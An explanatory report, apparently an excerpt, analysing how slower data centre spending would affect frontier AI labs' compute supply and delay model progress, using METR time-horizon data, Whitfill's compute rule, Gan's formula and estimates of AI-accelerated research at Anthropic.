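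| Lambda, a neocloud | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount, however little computing power it uses. An earlier draft of its prospectus covered $518 billion of spending, and the company said about 80% of that either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

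Such contracts give a lab good protection for chips that are already running, because a cloud company cannot hand those chips to a higher bidder halfway through the term. The SpaceXAI deal is the main exception, because SpaceX can also end it with 90 days' notice, and could then use the chips for its own models or rent them to someone else.

Contracts offer much less protection for capacity that suppliers have yet to build, so a general fall in data centre spending would do most of its damage there. Nscale bills Anthropic only for the capacity it delivers, and either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda does not secure a lease on the building in time. Anthropic also expects to take another $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, and its payments will depend on how much capacity its suppliers make available. If a supplier ran out of money, Anthropic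 would save the payments but would not get the compute.

Many suppliers need to borrow before they can deliver. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal from October in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google-designed chips are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. Lenders who grew nervous about AI might therefore refuse the next such deal or charge more for it, even if Anthropic still wanted the chips.

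Anthropic told investors that its business could suffer if the compute it gets from other companies is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. The company named this as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It expects to buy more short-term compute soon, so a shortage would raise its costs quickly, even though long contracts cover most of its committed spending.

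### Labs that own their chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can draw on parent companies that own far more computing power than the labs use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total and three times what DeepMind used. Without buying any new chips, Google could raise DeepMind's compute by roughly 30% by moving a tenth of its fleet to the lab.

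That reserve is smaller than it looks because most of the chips already have a use. Google expected just over half of its AI compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which has to honour contracts with Anthropic and other customers. Meta's recommender systems used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025, by outside estimates. Meta credits these systems with much of a 30% yearly rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos, so taking chips away from them would probably reduce its advertising revenue. Meta also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which exposes it to some of the same risks as OpenAI and Anthropic.

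Still, an owner can decide which of its activities to cut, while a lab that rents needs the agreement of its suppliers, some of which are competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a rival and have not been willing to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). If chips became scarcer, Google would have to choose between giving its uncommitted capacity to DeepMind and giving it to Anthropic. It would have some reason to choose Anthropic, a large customer in which it has invested, but Anthropic could not count on that.

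Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on these companies. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can shift work between suppliers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it also leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that partners power and operate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This gives Anthropic more control over who uses the chips, but also more direct responsibility for long leases. It also leaves the company exposed to the delays in permits and grid connections that hold up other builders.

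## How much would slower compute growth slow model development?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate that if a developer's research compute grew half as fast, its models would improve half as fast. By that rule, two years of flat data centre spending would delay AI progress by about nine months, and two years of halved spending would delay it by about 14 months. Those figures are uncertain because progress since 2024 has been faster than the rule predicts, and another formula, with weaker returns to compute, gives delays about a third as long.

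### How METR measures capability

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by time horizon, a metric introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The expert's time indicates how difficult the task is, and a model that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

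METR runs each model six times on every task in a set of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. METR measured the length of most tasks by hiring skilled professionals and timing their successful attempts, and it relies on estimates for the rest.

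Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could do tasks about 30 seconds long. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours in February 2026. From 2019 to 2025, the longest task length, or horizon, doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate what would follow if the growth in compute caused the growth in horizons.

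### From compute to time horizon

Their theory has four quantities. Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A measures the quality of algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice as much compute. The first equation describes capability:

Y = F(A × C)

Here F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and comes from the economics of research:

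rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ and β are positive numbers. The number λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

The result follows in four steps, all of them about growth rates.

1. In the capability equation, a 1% rise in A has the same effect as a 1% rise in C. If either one lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
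2. Dividing the algorithm equation by A gives growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. If algorithms improved any faster, the bottom would outgrow the top and slow them down. At the settled rate, growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, then C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. Therefore growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
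4. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth of Y.

Growth here is compound, so "half as fast" means that each doubling takes twice as long. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, doubling research compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. Roughly half of the effect comes directly from bigger training runs, and the rest comes from better algorithms found by running more experiments.

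### What the assumptions do

The steady trends cannot prove that compute was the cause. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have growth rates in a constant ratio, whatever drives them. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The causal claim therefore depends on the two equations, and especially on the assumption that experimental compute is the only thing that improves algorithms.

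That assumption leaves out researchers, both human and AI. It therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the algorithm equation, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff and one-third on compute. If staff numbers kept growing at the old rate, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute and so contributed little to past growth. If hiring slowed along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the slowdown would be 50% again.

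If algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of how much compute developers had, slower compute growth would affect progress only by making training runs smaller. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth of time horizons by about a quarter.

The assumption of a fixed split between training and experiments matters less. If compute for one grew faster than for the other, the result would be slightly off, but the error disappears when an extra unit of compute is worth as much in training as in experiments. A developer that divides its compute sensibly should be close to that point. The theory also ignores the time needed to turn new compute into better algorithms and finished models, so the effects of a cut would arrive later than the formula implies.

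### A test on two families of models

The theory implies that if algorithms stay the same, a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models. Each family's developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute.

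The researchers had 30 data points, covering about a ten-thousandfold range of training compute. The horizons for Llama came from METR's tasks, although the measurements were less careful than usual. For the other data points, they estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and found that a single common slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906).

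The biggest models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

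This is decent evidence for the capability equation, but it comes from only two families, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. The test deliberately holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about the algorithm equation, which accounts for almost half of the predicted effect of a compute slowdown.

Algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to an estimate from the same data. This agrees well with earlier research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

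Equal multiples of time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

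The best models' time horizon rose to 40 minutes between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Some of that growth probably required little real improvement, so a forecast based on it would overestimate later horizons. This matters less for comparing spending cases. If horizons keep rising steadily with compute, even at a lower rate, a nine-month delay in compute still delays horizons by nine months.

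### The forecast, and why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate past research compute. For future compute, they used the company's spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate, and that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

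On this path, AI models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033. They would have reached it in 2029 if the old compute trend had continued. The delay is two years for a one-week horizon and seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because a slowdown affects only the progress that comes after it. Suppose compute growth halved at the start of 2028. A milestone due one year later would take two years instead, while one due five years later would take ten. Since models reach a given task length at 50% reliability before they reach it at 80%, more of the progress towards the 80% milestone falls in the slow period.

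The long delays therefore depend heavily on what happens to compute after 2030, which nobody knows. They also depend on whether returns to compute stay constant. A curve that let returns decline matched the test data slightly better, and it increased the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. If returns rise with scale, the main forecast overstates the delays.

All of these delays could occur without a fall in spending. The forecast compares OpenAI's expected spending, which rises every year, with a trend in which compute more than triples annually until the milestone is reached.

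### From spending cuts to delays

In the first year of the earlier stock example, the world's stock of chips grew 2.4-fold with rising spending, 1.85-fold with flat spending and 1.4-fold with halved spending, or 1.28, 0.88 and 0.51 doublings. Growth was therefore 69% of the trend rate with flat spending and 40% with halved spending. Under the rule, if time horizons double every seven months while spending keeps growing, they double about every 10 months with flat spending and every 18 with halved spending.

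The newer stock figures, which start at the end of 2026, give almost the same result:

| Yearly spending from 2027 | Doubling time in 2027 | Doubling time in 2028 | Delay by the end of 2028 | Horizon at that point, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 7 months | 7 months | None | 100% |
| Stays flat | 10 months | 12 months | 9 months | About 40% |
| Halves, then stays there | 17 months | 17 months | 14 months | About 25% |

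If spending stays flat, the doubling time keeps lengthening as growth in the stock slows. It approaches 17 months if compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, as in the table, or two years if it improves by 30%.

The delay in months does not depend on how fast horizons were growing beforehand, if all of the growth comes from compute. If horizons doubled every four months instead of every seven, two years of flat spending would still cause a nine-month delay. But that delay would amount to about two doublings, so the horizon at the end of 2028 would be about a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

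Harder milestones are delayed longer here too. If a model has a 16-hour horizon and horizons would double every seven months without a cut, a one-month horizon, or about 170 working hours, is two years away. It would arrive about a year and a half late if spending stayed flat from the start, and almost three years late if spending halved. A one-year horizon, which is four years away on the trend, would arrive about four years late with flat spending and about six years late with halved spending. These estimates assume that spending would otherwise have kept rising steeply throughout, which is less plausible for more distant milestones.

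A leading lab's research compute could grow at a different rate from the world's total. If the two labs in the earlier example took half of all new chips in 2027, their compute would grow 3.4-fold with flat spending and 2.2-fold with halved spending, instead of the usual fourfold. By Whitfill's rule, a doubling that used to take seven months would then take eight months with flat spending and 12 with halved spending. After a year, the labs would be about one month behind their old trend with flat spending and five months behind with halved spending, compared with about four and seven months for the world's total compute.

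A lab could also gain some time by moving chips from serving customers to research. If OpenAI stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would roughly double. At fourfold yearly growth, that one-time gain equals about six months of progress.

Whitfill's rule implies that a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 10 or 11 months once the labs' compute grew only as fast as the total stock of compute, even if data centre spending kept growing at the same rate as before.

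### How the rule has done since

METR (2026) updated its measurements in January, using more and longer tasks. The trend since 2019 was unchanged, with time horizons doubling every 196 days. But they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

That is considerably faster than the rule predicts. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than its earlier growth. If its research compute grew at the same pace, time horizons should have doubled about every six months, but they doubled every three or four. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since the older set gave doubling times of 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024, though both are still shorter than predicted. Fithian's easy stretch cannot explain the whole difference either, because the best models had already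 passed time horizons of 30 minutes by the end of 2024.

Progress looks faster still in 2026, but the measurements are much less precise. In January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already above the long-run trend. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the five hours measured for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so this result alone cannot show that progress sped up.

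An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again found that capabilities were improving fast and that the improvement was getting harder to measure.

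METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, provides stronger evidence. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

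If METR is right, an important part of progress no longer follows the rule, but there are reasons for caution. The public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding about training compute leaves open whether experimental compute grew faster, which would speed up progress under Whitfill's theory too.

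The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR had access to internal figures on training compute, so its conclusion about that input deserves more weight. Both findings can still be right if Anthropic's staff or experiments grew faster than its training runs.

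The effect of a spending cut depends on whether the additional progress would continue with less compute. Suppose that half of current progress comes from compute and half from something a cut would not affect. The delays by the end of 2028 would then be about half as long, at four and seven months instead of nine and 14. But AI systems that help with research also need chips, so a shortage would affect them too.

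The theory from Whitfill and colleagues also leaves out inference, the compute used while a model is working, though it counts training and experiments. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the recent improvement to methods that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Horizons could therefore have grown partly because developers spent more compute on each task. A shortage would make that compute more expensive too, so a cut in spending could affect the performance of existing models and the development of new ones.

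The forecast slowdown is not due yet, because OpenAI's projections showed fast growth until about 2028. So far the company has matched or exceeded those projections. It plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, which should buy roughly four times as much compute if the price per unit keeps falling at the usual rate.

Revenue could also pay for fast compute growth for longer than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. If compute keeps growing as fast beyond 2028, the forecast date of 2033 for one-month tasks is too late. A deliberate cut would then also delay development more, because there would be more growth to lose.

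### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are clearly specified and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at 80% reliability, models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. The benchmark-based estimate for the best models is 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

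Some of that difference is to be expected, because METR's human testers lack the background that an experienced employee brings to a task, so they take longer. Even so, a 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If real-work horizons followed the same trend as METR's, they would reach any given length about three years later. A spending cut would lengthen that delay. At the rates in the first row of change, each doubling takes three months longer with flat spending, which adds about 15 months in total, and ten months longer with halved spending, which adds about four years.

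### If progress depends less on compute

The economist Li Gan uses a formula with weaker returns to compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long an international agreement to pause AI development could last. His calculation starts at a future point where AI can automate machine learning engineering, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Between those points:

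pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

With the exponent of one-half, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its pace. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period, as better models help build their successors. Gan's assumptions include the exponent and a doubling of compute every six months, and he describes his numbers as a scenario rather than estimates.

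In Gan's formula the pace of progress depends on how much compute a developer has, while in Whitfill's it depends on how fast that compute is growing. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would fade under Whitfill's formula, though algorithms would go on improving for a while at a falling rate. Under Gan's, progress would continue at its current pace, and would speed up as the models became more useful for research.

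Gan does not apply his formula to data centre spending, but the stock example makes it possible to do so. Capability in his formula depends on accumulated research effort, which is the square root of research compute added up over time. The delay is therefore how much earlier than the end of 2028 uninterrupted spending growth would have produced the same total effort. Research productivity does not affect the delay, because it depends only on the capability already reached.

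| Yearly spending from 2027 | Delay by the end of 2028, Whitfill's rule | Delay by the end of 2028, Gan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 9 months | About 3 months |
| Halves, then stays there | 14 months | 4–5 months |
| Stops | Up to 24 months | About 7 months |

Both columns assume that research compute grows in step with the world's stock and that no chips retire.

Whitfill's rule fits the period from 2019 to 2025 better than Gan's formula does. OpenAI's research compute more than tripled each year. If progress is measured in doublings of the time horizon, a square-root formula like Gan's, with constant research productivity, implies that progress should have sped up by about 80% a year. METR instead found a fairly steady trend over most of that period. Gan's formula could match that trend only if research productivity had been falling, but he assumes it rises once AI can do much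 of the research.

Anthropic's progress recently sped up without faster growth in training compute, which looks more like Gan's scenario. That is a reason to expect shorter delays than under Whitfill's rule, but one year of data from one company is too little to establish the square-root relationship.

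## Could better algorithms and AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Better algorithms and AI researchers could probably make up for part of a compute shortage, but are unlikely to make up for all of it, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and AI researchers also need it to run. How much they could make up for depends mainly on whether research labour can replace experiments. One study estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. The best evidence from 2026, on AI's role in Anthropic's research, is compatible with either answer.

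### The case that they could

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, about a third as much as the year before, according to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. If that rate held regardless of how much compute developers had, a developer that lost half its compute could train its planned model less than eight months late.

Some improvements need hardly any training. A developer can write better instructions for a finished model, or improve the agent software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the later stages of training have also generally used much less compute than the first. That may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

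A new method can also raise the pace of progress. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a one-time jump in capability, and Epoch AI finds they have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's computing power grew only a little faster than before in those years. But reasoning models use much more compute per answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effect from that of other changes developers made at about the same time. One of its four measures showed no acceleration.

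AI that does research would strengthen the case that better research could make up for missing compute. A lab could run many copies of an AI researcher instead of having to find and hire more people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated AI researcher as a company goal, and The Indian Express reports a target date of March 2028. With enough cheap AI labour, a lab could design each experiment more carefully and learn as much with fewer chips.

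### Why research takes compute

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that labour and compute therefore limit each other, since progress requires both good ideas and the chips to test them.

AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research labour as physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. In that model, a lab that lost half its chips would also lose half its AI researchers, until better algorithms let it run more of them on each chip.

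### A formula for replacing compute with labour

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula, in which this elasticity is constant, to AI research:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

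Suppose γ and σ are both ½, so the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). A lab that starts with K = L = 1 then has a research effort of 1. Ten times as much labour would raise that to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour would raise it only to 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Loss of effort if compute halves | The same loss for a lab with 10 times the labour | Labour needed to make up for the halving |
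|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 27% | 11% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 29% | 29% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33% | 48% | No amount is enough |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |

The table covers only the effort that goes into better algorithms. Halving compute would also shrink training runs, which would slow progress further.

The two columns of losses matter most for judging a spending cut, because AI will get better at research whether or not spending is cut. Suppose a lab loses half its compute while AI tools double its research labour. If σ is 1, its research continues at the old pace, and the lab may not notice a slowdown. But its research would have been 41% faster if it had the tools and had kept all of its compute.

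Better AI researchers make a cut in compute less harmful if labour can substitute for compute. If the two are complements, the cut does more harm when researchers are better, because they produce more ideas than the lab can test and each lost chip slows progress more.

The elasticity, σ, also affects whether a software-only singularity is possible. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, it would happen only if each improvement made the next easier to find. They consider that implausible because human researchers could then produce the same runaway progress without AI.

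### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

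Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of units of compute. It divides a lab's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models, assuming that a method has to be tested at close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

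Both versions start from the same fact, that labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages over those years. Labs spent a larger share on compute as it got cheaper, which implies that they were using it in place of researchers and that the two are substitutes. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. Labs spent a larger share on these experiments even as they got more expensive, so they evidently found them hard to do without, which implies that compute and researchers are complements.

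The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" because of it. The first version's result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and researchers complements.

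Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a lab can try many ideas on few chips.

### How much compute past inventions needed

Barnett found that many important methods came from small experiments. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, since some methods need many chips for only a short time.

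The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that many operations in 28 hours. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed hardly any operations but required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations.

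Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The share was also about half when the limit was eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 operations in 2028, and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even a severe spending cut would leave it with plenty for experiments of this size.

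Barnett's totals omit failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method still helps in larger models. These omissions could be large, since a hundred attempts at 10^24 operations each would use as much compute as one to ten of the biggest training runs of 2025. But the researchers in his sample were working when compute was fairly plentiful, and in a shortage they could run smaller tests and give up sooner on unpromising ideas.

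### Gains that appear only at large scale

A method can take little compute to invent and still need a lot to be useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold saving in training compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They first removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

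They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies that the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and methods that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. Together, these explain a reduction of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on the size of the training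 run. For a small run of 10^16 operations, the total reduction might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

These results make it less likely that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year without more compute. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the saving that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. Even if the entire remainder came from methods that help equally at every scale, such methods would have improved efficiency only 17-fold in 11 years, or 29% a year. At that rate, making up for the loss of half the compute would take 2.7 years instead of eight months.

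Researchers could still make a major invention during a compute shortage. Switching to Transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 even at 2017 training budgets. But such an invention might be harder to recognise, because a method that helps mainly at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

The main weakness of the study is its long extrapolation from tiny models. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction, and the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the saving. They did not test better training data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

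### What AI has added to research at Anthropic

By 2026 AI was doing enough research to affect the pace of progress. METR's November investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to excerpts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025.

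AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers and does not replace them. According to CNA, METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Naam calculates that AI reliably completes only short tasks for OpenAI's staff, which also suggests that people are still needed. If research tasks are complements, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, the work that only people can do delays the rest and limits the speed-up.

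Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor, because their supply of compute does not automatically grow with their output. In July, METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that speeding up labour fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this formula, if compute stayed the same, labour would have to rise 3.2-fold to produce the 1.9-fold speed-up in METR's benchmark data.

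Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

If the polls were right, Tadepalli's formula would predict progress 3.9 times as fast, twice what METR measured. With the same weights but a σ of ½, it would predict progress 2.0 times as fast. The measured acceleration therefore fits either a moderate gain in productivity with fairly easy substitution of labour for compute, or a very large gain that a shortage of compute mostly cancels out. In the second case, without more compute, even unlimited AI labour could raise the pace to only 2.2 times the original.

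METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. That counts against the second explanation, but METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks is likely. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to give them more chips to test the extra ideas. If labour and compute rose by the same factor, compute would account for 45% of their joint effect. That would reduce AI's own share of the acceleration from 80%, METR's rough estimate, to 44%.

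This argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and the public has no figures to check it. Anthropic told investors that it has less compute than it needs, so it may have been unable to expand its experiments so quickly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track both AI's share of research and how the company divides its compute. Tracking these figures over time would help separate the two causes.

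The 2026 evidence counts against a strict version of the view that progress follows compute. But Anthropic's total compute grew throughout, so its experience does not show how well AI researchers would do with flat or shrinking compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, halving research compute would still slow algorithmic progress by 27%, no matter how productive AI had made the researchers.

### Chinese developers under export controls

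China is the closest thing to a real-world test, because the US has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips there since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are among the world's biggest cloud investors, so they are probably limited more by a lack of chips than by a lack of money.

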